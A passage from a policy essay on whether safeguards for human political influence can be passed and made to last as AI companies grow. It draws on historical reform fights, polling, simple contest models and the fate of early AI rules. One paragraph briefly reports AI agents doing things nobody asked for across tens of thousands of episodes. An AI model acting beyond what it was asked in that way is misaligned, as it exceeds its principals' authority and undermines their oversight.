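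Of the five cases, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the strong conclusion. Congress gave the commission real power just a few years after railroads had made up most of the stock market, building on a law that had looked like a failure. That power lasted until 1980, when Congress largely deregulated the industry. The commission closed after 108 years, having outlasted by decades the monopoly it was meant to control, as American Heritage complains.

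### Utility holding companies

In the 1920s a few holding companies, firms that exist to own other firms, bought up electricity companies across the United States. They stacked one company on top of another until neither state regulators nor investors could easily tell who owned what. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating them in 1928. The Depression then ruined many of their shareholders, and in 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed to abolish the largest holding companies.

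Congress soon received a flood of telegrams against this "death sentence". The manager of the telegraph office in the small town of Warren, Pennsylvania, testified that a utility company's representative had written the messages, taken 1,300 names from the city directory and paid for all the telegrams, according to Papers Past's *Bogus Telegrams*. Senator Hugo Black's committee later showed that private citizens had paid for only three of about 15,000 telegrams, according to the U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation*.

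The campaign got part of what it wanted when Roosevelt accepted a softer version of the death sentence. The Public Utility Holding Company Act still broke up companies with too many layers, and mostly confined the rest to single connected systems that states could regulate. It passed seven years after the inquiry began, much faster than the other reforms, and remained law for seventy years. Black's investigation also produced the first congressional system for registering lobbyists.

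Black needed rough methods to get the evidence. According to Time's *Black Booty*, officials of one group of companies testified that they had burned or otherwise disposed of their copies of the telegrams, so the committee could get them only from the telegraph companies. *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito 2018) describes how the committee obtained copies of millions of telegrams, looked at opponents' tax returns and widened its inquiry to critics of the New Deal in general. The press, Congress and the courts objected. Someone who wants to protect people's influence over the state should be uneasy about this precedent, because the state read its critics' telegrams.

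### Tobacco

The Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health official, reported in 1964 that smoking kills. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets the next year but gave no agency general authority over what cigarettes contained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed that authority in 1996. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never granted it (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

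Individual smokers had been suing tobacco companies since the 1950s, usually without success. In the 1990s state attorneys general sued the companies to recover what the states had spent on treating sick smokers. Lawsuits also forced the release of internal documents showing that the companies had known much more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. A settlement in 1997 failed because it needed approval from Congress, where the industry had many allies. In 1998 the two sides reached a settlement that did not need Congress's approval, in which the companies agreed to pay the states every year and limit their advertising, and the states dropped their claims.

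Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009 by 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. The act let the FDA regulate how companies make, market and sell cigarettes, but not ban cigarettes.

Those margins are less impressive than they look, because Americans had been giving up smoking for over thirty years by the time Congress voted. Average consumption fell from about 4,400 cigarettes per adult a year in the early 1960s to about 1,200 in 2012. If the closing-window argument is even roughly right that AI companies will gain power, waiting for them to decline in the same way would be a poor plan.

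### The carbon cap

In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have capped US carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Its supporters included large businesses as well as environmental groups, and the Republican candidate in the 2008 election had backed a similar policy. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader gave up on it without holding a vote.

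Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the Waxman–Markey bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that the combined lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. emLab, an environmental research group in California, puts the expected cost to society of that 13-point drop at $60 billion, which implies the bill was worth about $460 billion.

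The study's other findings matter more for AI. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than companies that expected to gain, so opponents can have the advantage even when both sides spend similar amounts. Each extra dollar had less effect than the one before. If that holds for AI companies, a firm that becomes ten times richer won't become ten times better at blocking laws. After all the lobbying, the bill's estimated odds of passing were still not far from even, so something else has to explain much of its failure.

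*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) attributes the failure of the cap-and-trade climate bill to the reformers' strategy. They bargained with executives and senators in Washington and built little support elsewhere. When Tea Party protesters filled town halls in the summer of 2009, few people came to argue for the bill. Health reformers faced the same recession, president and Senate, but they had invested in organising around the country, and their bill passed. Others blame the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their sixtieth vote. Both explanations could be true, since a climate bill with more support might have survived the loss of one senator.

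Skocpol also thinks the attempt made later ones harder, because it provoked opponents to organise and helped turn Republicans against any climate law. The closing-window argument leaves out this drawback of acting early. The chance to pass a carbon cap did disappear quickly, but because one party changed its mind, not because oil and coal companies had suddenly become much richer.

### Would the same pressures work on AI firms?

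Revolt depended more than any other pressure on people being economically necessary. In Jamaica the rebels were also the workforce, so by refusing to work they destroyed the value of what the owners were defending. AI would weaken revolt more than any other pressure. But people who don't work for a company can still make an investment less attractive by refusing planning permission, as voters did with data centres in 2026, or by refusing to buy its products.

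Other crises don't require anyone's labour. The Depression discredited the utility companies, although their customers had done nothing to cause the Depression. A serious AI accident, or a crash in AI shares that wiped out people's savings, could do the same to AI companies. But a crisis helps reformers only if the public blames the industry for it. In 2009 the recession made people worry more about jobs than about the climate, and opponents of a carbon cap could say that it would eliminate even more jobs. And if Ova is right that people adjust to slow declines, a gradual loss of influence may never cause a crisis.

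Wider suffrage, or at least the removal of Britain's rotten boroughs, helped to end slavery. People don't lose the vote when they lose their jobs, although fear of revolt may have helped them win it. Expanding suffrage again would be difficult because rich democracies have already given nearly every adult the vote, so reformers can't call on a large group of new voters. They could still change the nearest modern equivalent of rotten boroughs, which is rules that give a minority a veto, such as the US Senate's 60-vote rule.

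Rival businesses mattered most in the fight over railroads. They could matter again, since hospitals, banks and manufacturers will all want cheap AI from suppliers that can't exploit their dependence. They would want this even if they employed no people. But their aims may have little to do with human influence. Western merchants wanted lower freight rates and supported a law that delivered them. A business coalition might likewise win strict limits on what AI companies can charge, without any interest in whether citizens can still steer the government.

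Disclosure worked against utilities and tobacco companies because somebody outside the company had the evidence or could force the company to hand it over. AI could help with disclosure by searching millions of documents for the few that matter. But Black got the telegrams from companies that had no stake in the electricity business. If an AI company ran a covert campaign through its own models, the records would be on its own servers. As AI systems replace staff, fewer employees will also be in a position to leak a memo.

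Courts have not reliably helped reformers. They let the states get around Congress in the tobacco case, but they also severely weakened the first railroad law and threw out the FDA's first tobacco rule. A plaintiff doesn't have to be economically useful to win in court, but usually has to show a measurable loss, as the states did with hospital bills. Someone who has lost a job to AI could perhaps claim lost wages, but it is hard to see what a citizen would claim for having slightly less say over the government than ten years earlier.

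Compensation removes the motive to resist, while the other methods overcome the resistance. It can work on companies as well as slave owners. Meng and Rode think the carbon bill would have been more likely to pass if it had given more of the free permits to the companies most opposed to it. For AI, a payment on the scale of the one in 1833, which was 5% of GDP, would equal about two years of current US investment in data centres. That is a huge sum, but governments have borrowed more in emergencies.

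The price of a buyout depends heavily on timing. British slave owners sold after revolts had made their property less valuable, which may help explain why they accepted less than abolitionists had once expected to pay. Owners of AI companies expect them to become far more valuable, so each year of growth makes them more expensive to buy out. This supports acting early, unless AI shares crash and a buyout could become affordable again.

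Compensation also can't win over every kind of opponent. The slave owners were paid to give up an asset. Under a safeguard for human influence, a company would give up some control but keep its models and data centres, and it could spend the compensation on regaining that control. Compensating companies for a token tax would be even stranger, since the government would be returning what it had just collected.

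Most of these pressures, then, don't require people to be economically necessary, and none of them has stopped working yet. The best reason to think AI could be different is that it is so general. Earlier industries each dominated one part of the economy, and reformers beat them with help from the other parts. Railroads did not supply the research tools that judges used, and electricity companies did not own the telegraph, but one AI company might one day supply software to the courts, the investigators, the newspapers and the rival businesses. The record is encouraging if AI companies dominate only one part of the economy, but it is a much weaker guide if every possible ally of reform comes to depend on them.

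### The reforms nobody remembers

Four of these five reforms passed, but that doesn't show that reformers usually win. Historians write about abolition because it happened. Suppose reformers try to restrain dominant industries 100 times, 80 attempts never reach a vote, and 12 of the other 20 become law. Counting only the attempts that reached a vote would give a success rate of 60%, when the actual rate is 12%.

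Some of the blocking in these cases would be easy to miss. In 1823, Canning blocked Buxton's proposal by getting the Commons to agree to something harmless instead, so the record shows a step towards reform. The Senate never voted on the carbon cap, and people remember it mainly because the House had passed it. If a committee chair quietly dropped a proposal after meeting a lobbyist, there would be hardly any trace.

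There is a smaller bias in the other direction. Few people write books about industries that give way early without much of a fight, either. The industries we call "dominant" are also usually ones that put up a long struggle, so a list of them will tend to exaggerate how long reform takes.

Railroad regulation still shows that reform against a dominant industry is possible. But five hand-picked cases can't establish how likely such reform is, or show that the odds for AI safeguards in 2035 will be similar to those for railroad regulation in 1906. The cases also come from only two countries, both of which had elected legislatures and fairly independent courts throughout. Reformers in a state without these institutions would have had fewer ways to challenge an industry.

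### The cost of winning late

Even successful reforms came too late for many of the people they were meant to help. More than 700,000 people were enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban on the slave trade took effect in 1808, and they or their children waited another 26 years to be legally free. In the 45 years between the Surgeon General's report and the 2009 Act, the average American adult, non-smokers included, smoked at least 54,000 cigarettes. The tobacco industry wasn't responsible for all of that delay, and warnings, taxes and advertising limits reduced the harm in the meantime. Still, it is little reassurance that reform usually arrives after a generation or two.

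For most harms, a long delay doesn't make eventual reform less likely. The delay in tobacco reform was terrible for public health, but smokers had the same vote in 1990 as in 1964 and could join the same lawsuits. The case against the industry also grew stronger as evidence accumulated each year.

A loss of political influence is different because it takes away what people would use to reverse it. Slavery is the only one of the five cases in which the harm itself kept its victims out of politics. Enslaved people still had allies in Britain who could vote or petition, and their owners couldn't produce sugar without them. People who had lost their influence to AI-empowered actors might have no such allies, since nearly everyone could be in the same position, and nobody would need their work.

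## How fast the chance of reform falls

If the chance of passing a safeguard falls slowly, reformers can lose a few times and try again. If passage goes from likely to hopeless in two or three years, they may get only one attempt. The sharpness of the window is how steeply the chance falls over a given period. Nobody has measured it, but a simple formula helps show what it depends on.

### A contest between reformers and blockers

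Suppose two sides fight over a bill with resources such as money, staff and allies. Economists often describe contests like this with a formula of the following kind:

chance of enactment = (sR)^k / ((sR)^k + B^k)

Here R is the reformers' resources and B is the blockers'. Salience, s, multiplies R because a campaign achieves more when voters already care about the issue. The exponent k measures how much an advantage affects the outcome. If k is 0, resources make no difference and the bill passes half the time, while if k is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

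Let R be 100 and s be 1, and let the blockers' resources grow:

| Blockers' resources (B) | Chance if k = 1 | Chance if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 33% | 6% |

The blockers grow fourfold in both columns. Reformers still have a one-in-three chance at the end when k is 1, but when k is 4 they go from almost certain to win to almost certain to lose. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real value of k or has a unit for measuring political resources.

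For a given R, how sharply the chance of reform falls depends on k and on how fast the blockers' resources, B, grow relative to salience, s. If s doubles whenever B doubles, the chance doesn't fall at all, whatever k is. But suppose the sides start out even, B doubles every year, and s grows by 50% a year. After three years the chance is 30% if k is 1 and 3% if k is 4.

Reformers can also try more than once. With a 33% chance each time, they would win at least one of five attempts 87% of the time. With a 6% chance, they would do so only 26% of the time. (This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is generous, because whatever sank the first bill may well sink the second.)

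Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side won only about half the time, which suggests that k is close to 0 for a typical issue, though the presence of money on both sides may have hidden some of money's effect. k is probably higher for a technical rule that gets little public attention than for a public fight, where a scandal or an election can make the favourite lose.

### How much voters care

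Americans' opinions of AI have hardly changed since 2023. The share who feel more concerned than excited about it jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% each year through 2026 (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

The priority Americans give AI has risen a lot. In December 2025, only 7% of people polled picked AI as one of the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. Support for more regulation of AI rose much less over the same period, from 60% to 66%.

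The priority voters give AI is closer to what s stands for in the formula. A voter who wants AI regulated but votes on the price of groceries gives politicians little reason to act. In the October poll, 61% of people picked inflation. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's pre-election polling. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

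In other post-election polling, over half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. Both results can be right, since a voter can care about AI without putting it first. Cygnal's respondents also ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. A politician can therefore please voters by restraining AI firms, but probably won't yet lose an election for failing to do so.

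The public's demands on AI only partly match safeguards for human influence. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but someone can want this without minding which humans are in control. Labow also reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, more than trust either one. That leaves room for a bipartisan bill, or for both parties to neglect the issue.

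Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* warned in April 2026 that people worried about catastrophic risks were a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, behind environmental and labour groups with more members and bigger lobbies. People who want safeguards for human influence could be in the same position. In that case, s could be high for a law on electricity bills but low for a limit on automated government.

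Voters' comments to Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, provide some more encouraging evidence. Mills quotes him as saying that they weren't angry about any one thing, but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". These safeguards are meant to address a similar concern, although Mamo's account is one adviser's impression.

### How fast the blockers are growing

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year.

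Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, largely because it bought expensive computing power at short notice. But politics costs little compared with the money the company has available. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A tenth of 1% of that would be nearly twice what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races.

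It matters a great deal whether B measures what firms could spend or what they do spend. Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia grew by nearly 60% over the same year. Suppose the two sides began that year evenly matched, R stayed the same, and s tripled, like the share of people who call AI a top priority:

| Growth of B | Chance if k = 1 | Chance if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, like lobbying | 65% | 93% |
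| Twelvefold, like Anthropic's revenue | 20% | 0.4% |

The chance of reform either rose or collapsed over the year, depending on the measure. Lobbying is the better measure for the fights so far, but those were mostly over duties that cost companies little. The record since 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to how large B would be in a fight over a large tax or a limit on the companies' power.

Both measures are imperfect. Anthropic has supported some safety laws, so part of its money should count toward R for those laws. Also, s doesn't necessarily triple when three times as many people call AI a priority.

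### Fear of job loss

Job losses could help reformers by making voters care, but could also hurt them by taking away workers' power to strike. In the most pessimistic view, both happen at once, and people notice the danger only after they have lost the means to fight it.

Fear of job losses seems to have grown before AI has had much effect on jobs. The share of US workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year to 27%, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Yet AI's effects on jobs still looked small to Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. People in other countries worry too, according to a survey of 37 countries described in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

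But attention only helps reformers who have something to propose. When asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo told Newsweek's panel that there wasn't yet a robust set of answers. Mamo mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but said it would be hard to prove that automation had caused a particular job loss.

If Ova is right that people get used to lower living standards within a few years, salience could rise and then fall while leverage only falls. Suppose the reformers' resources go from 100 to 80 to 60, salience from 1 to 3 to 1.5, and the blockers' resources from 100 to 200 to 400. If k is 4, the chance of reform rises from 50% to 67%, then drops to 0.3%. Anyone who extrapolated from the first two periods would wrongly conclude that reform could wait.

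### Published closing dates

In an anonymous simulation posted online, the opportunity for reform ends in about 2027. The simulation assumes that AI companies gain power as their models improve and replace workers. Public awareness lags visible unemployment by about a year and a half, and laws lag awareness by another two and a half years. Lobbying then weakens the laws that pass. The simulation calculates a law's effective force by multiplying its strength by the share of the process that companies have not captured, so if they have captured 90%, a law at 60% of full strength has an effective force of 6%.

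The companies reach 60% of power, the simulation's crisis point, in 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers. By then, laws retain less than 8% of their force in every scenario.

The 2027 date depends heavily on the assumed delays. If laws come about four years after unemployment becomes visible, layoffs first noticed in 2026 can't lead to a law before 2030. But public concern about AI grew in 2026 without mass unemployment, and several states had already passed AI laws.

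The simulation also bases the growth of capture on the growth of lobbying, including OpenAI's nearly sevenfold increase between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's spending then grew by only about 70% in 2025. The simulation's author promised to become more pessimistic if lobbying more than tripled each year for two more years, but it has grown much more slowly than that. The author also treats AI companies as a fairly unified group and chose the 60% threshold without deriving it. The author accepts that the dates could be wrong by three to five years, which is a large error for a window that supposedly closes in 2027.

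Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives a later date for a different kind of closing. Sahoo models how governments could lose the ability to question AI systems and make decisions without them:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions that a government hands to AI without human deliberation. Sahoo sets the yearly loss of capacity from handing over every decision, δ, at 8%. A further 9%, α, is lost only in years when officials don't use their skills. A government that delegated everything and let its skills go unused would lose 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years.

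Once capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than governments are willing to pay. Sahoo estimates that governments would reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 8 to 12 years if they lose capacity faster and 40 to 50 if they lose it more slowly. Counting from 2026, the full range is 2034 to 2076.

The equation has no term for hiring or training anyone, so capacity can only fall or stay the same, and it will eventually cross any threshold if the losses continue. All three versions therefore reach the threshold, though Sahoo says their agreement shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on particular numbers. The date depends on where the threshold is, which Sahoo describes as an open research question. At a loss of 17% a year, a government would reach half its original capacity in about 4 years, a tenth in about 12, and 3% in about 19.

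The evidence for the loss rates is also weak. Much of it concerns individual skills or outsourcing, and one study that Sahoo cites as evidence that skills fade without practice is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

Sahoo tests the idea on the US federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, but the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007, so the percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the trend is real, almost all of it came before governments used advanced AI, so it can't show how fast AI erodes their abilities.

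The two dates shouldn't be averaged or treated as a range, because the simulation estimates when laws stop being able to restrain companies, while Sahoo estimates when governments can no longer rebuild their own competence. For example, a country could pass a strong AI law in 2035 and have nobody left to enforce it in 2045.

### The dispute over pace

How long reform remains possible depends on how fast AI improves and how fast people adopt it. In April 2026, Transformer reported forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. His estimate was mid-2028. If AI can do most other office work soon afterwards, people could lose much of their bargaining power before the next US president finishes a first term.

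Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace to depend instead on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone changes how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

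They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is wise because results like these go out of date quickly.

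Transformer also reported in April on a survey of more than 150 economists, AI experts and forecasters, whose results fall somewhere between these views. Most respondents expected AI to be far more capable by 2030, but the economists didn't expect unprecedented economic fallout in the near future.

Slow adoption would preserve people's leverage for longer, because employers would still need them, but it wouldn't necessarily hold back AI companies' political power. Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue equals only about 0.2% of US GDP, so a company can grow very large while most workplaces change little. B could therefore rise quickly even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about slow adoption.

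Slow institutions also delay reform. Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to design, pass and put into practice. If people keep most of their leverage for fifteen years, reformers have five years to spare, but if people keep it for only eight, reformers would finish two years too late even if they started now. Expecting a slower transition doesn't commit anyone to waiting. Kapoor and colleagues expect one, and they still think that institutions need serious reform to cope with AI.

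### Accidents and elections

An accident can raise salience, s, overnight. With R at 100, B at 200 and k at 4, the chance of reform is 6%. If an accident quadruples s, the chance rises to 94%. But if B has reached 1,000, the same accident raises the chance only to about 2.5%. An accident can therefore make reform likely again, but as B grows, it must raise salience by more to do so.

The autumn of 2026 was a partial test. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*. AI rose fastest as a political priority in these months, though the election season may explain part of the rise. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

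Governments mostly responded by "debating, drafting and waiting", in Parekh's words. That may be too harsh after only a few weeks, since legislatures rarely pass anything important so fast. But if attention fades before a bill is ready, the accident will have led to little reform. Reformers who already have a draft bill and a sponsor can make better use of a short period of attention.

An accident may also lead to a law that does not protect human influence. After an AI agent causes harm, voters will probably want better testing or more government power over AI companies. Testing could prevent the next accident without increasing citizens' influence, and emergency powers could reduce it.

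Elections give reformers new chances on a known schedule, which makes them easier to prepare for. But if B doubles every year until the next US president takes office in January 2029, reformers may gain a friendlier president and still have a worse chance of success than they would have had with a similar president in 2026.

### Signs that the window is closing

Several quantities in the contest have rough indicators. Those below are for the United States, where most available figures come from.

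| Indicator | Late 2026 | What would suggest closing |
|---|---|---|
| People who call AI a top-five priority | 21%, up from 7% | A lasting fall while AI firms keep growing |
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Up nearly 60% in a year | Growth that catches up with revenue |
| Leading developers' positions on safety laws | Divided | United opposition that wins |
| Popular bills to restrain AI firms | Some pass in weakened form | Repeated defeats while voters care strongly |
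| Workers' bargaining power | Labour's share at a record low, but hours worked stable | Strikes that no longer disrupt production |
| Officials' challenges to AI recommendations | No good measure | Officials miss errors they used to catch |

Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI decisions, and how long experts stay in jobs focused on preventing problems. Challenges could fall because officials are missing more mistakes or because AI is making fewer. A government could tell the difference by planting errors in some recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. Sahoo also suggests tracking the gap in speed between human and AI decisions, but this is less useful because the gap will widen as AI gets faster, even if people keep full control.

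Defeats in the legislature would be the most direct evidence that the chance of reform has fallen, but they accumulate slowly. Reformers with a steady 50% chance of passing each bill would lose three in a row one time in eight, so three defeats would be weak evidence. They would lose five in a row only 3% of the time. At one serious attempt a year, they would need five years to become fairly confident that their chances had fallen, but in the earlier example with k at 4, the chance of reform drops from 50% to 3% in three years.

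## Making safeguards hard to repeal

Passing a safeguard early achieves little if it is gone by the time AI firms are powerful. The record of three of the best-known early AI rules is discouraging. By December 2026, a new president had revoked one, a state legislature had replaced another before it took effect, and the EU had postponed the heaviest duties in the third.

### Three early rules

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Another order that week, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The budget office replaced its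 guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, and the reporting duty lapsed, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*.

Nobody has restored the order, but government testing returned about a year and a half after the revocation, as a request to companies. In June 2026, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*). The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*). Later that month, it announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’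 executive order and industry accord*).

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025 and postponed the act to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

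A replacement bill appeared four days later. It passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, one of its main sponsors, had also sponsored the original act. The new law removed companies' specific duty to take care to avoid discrimination, along with requirements to run risk programmes, assess their systems' impact and report to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. Companies must still tell people when software has influenced an important decision, explain a refusal within 30 days, and in some cases let people ask for human review.

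The original Colorado AI Act never went into operation, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) noted in late November. Its replacement is due to start on January 1, 2027. In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the replacement, though EPIC thinks the rewrite may have left xAI with little to sue over. The US Chamber of Commerce is still asking for at least twelve more months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The state has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this "does not bind future enforcement decisions".

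The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. A researcher at the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that biased AI could now deny people loans without their knowledge. The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

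The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of sixteen months, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of a year.

Some of this delay happened because technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to follow these standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. The omnibus also made the law stricter in places, banning apps that make fake nude images of real people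 and giving more power to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties were both vulnerable before they took effect. Companies could already see what compliance would cost them, but nobody had yet used the rules to win a job appeal or a loan, so nobody had a benefit to lose if they were repealed. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI and its duties for general-purpose models had applied since 2025, and they largely survived the omnibus, although the EU softened a duty to train staff in using AI that had also started. This is a problem for anyone who wants to pass a token tax early and have it take effect later, because opponents would have years to attack the tax before it paid for anything.

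We can't tell from these cases how often early safeguards fail, since they are well known partly because governments changed them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are still in force or due to take effect. AI firms' growing power also explains only part of the changes. Order 14110 was revoked because the party behind it lost an election, and Colorado's governor already had doubts about the AI Act when he signed it.

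### How a yearly risk adds up

If a rule has the same chance p of repeal every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n. Small differences in p add up:

| Yearly chance of repeal | Still standing after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The annual risk of repeal is unlikely to stay constant. It probably jumps after a change of government, as with Executive Order 14110, and falls once people have organised their lives around a rule. But if AI-empowered actors keep gaining power, the risk will tend to rise. A rule with a 3% risk in its first year that rises by two percentage points each year has only a 27% chance of lasting ten years, which is lower than if the risk were a steady 10%.

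Durability also affects whether it is worth hurrying. Suppose reformers can make one attempt, with a 50% chance of success today or a 30% chance in five years, and they want a law to be in force ten years from now. With a 10% yearly risk of repeal, acting today gives them a 17% chance (0.5 × 0.35) and waiting gives them 18% (0.3 × 0.59). The later law is less likely to pass but has less time in which to be lost. With a 3% risk, acting today gives 37% and waiting gives 26%. So even if the chance of reform falls quickly, acting early may gain nothing in the long run unless reformers can also make the law last. (They would still get some years of protection from a law that later disappeared.)

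### Formal and functional entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish two forms. Formal entrenchment changes the legal rules for holding elections, passing and repealing laws, or amending a constitution. Functional entrenchment leaves those rules alone and changes who has power under them, such as through policies that strengthen allies or weaken opponents. A law that made it easier to form unions might become entrenched this way, because unions would campaign to keep it.

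Some of their historical examples are unattractive. In the 1940s, white conservatives in the American South used restrictive labour laws to help keep themselves in office, as Sachs explained on the blog OnLabor. Those laws had some of the same effects as poll taxes, though they didn't mention voting.

Paul Starr's *Entrenchment* (2019) describes how private wealth can be entrenched too. European aristocrats kept their estates whole by leaving them to the eldest son, and the estates gave each new generation the political influence to protect the inheritance rules. On this view, some interests are entrenched before any safeguard is adopted. Property law, company law and existing contracts protect the owners of AI companies, and courts enforce them every day.

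### Constitutions, ballot measures and treaties

Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Any 13 states can therefore block a repeal that the rest of the country wants. Americans have repealed only one amendment, the ban on alcohol, which lasted nearly 14 years. But any 13 states can also block a new safeguard. Its supporters could hardly ever win the required 38 states unless their support was already so broad that they probably wouldn't need to worry about repeal for a long time.

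A clause can also remain in a constitution without being enforced. The Fifteenth Amendment has banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870, yet Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why constitutions ever restrain people strong enough to ignore them.

A simple majority can entrench a law in California. If voters pass a law by ballot initiative, the legislature can't repeal it without asking them again, unless the initiative says otherwise. Voters strengthened the state's privacy law this way in 2020, but they left the rules on automated decisions to regulators, and businesses don't have to follow those rules until January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them by giving a trained employee the authority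 to change each decision. (That could be a good result, if the employee has time to think.)

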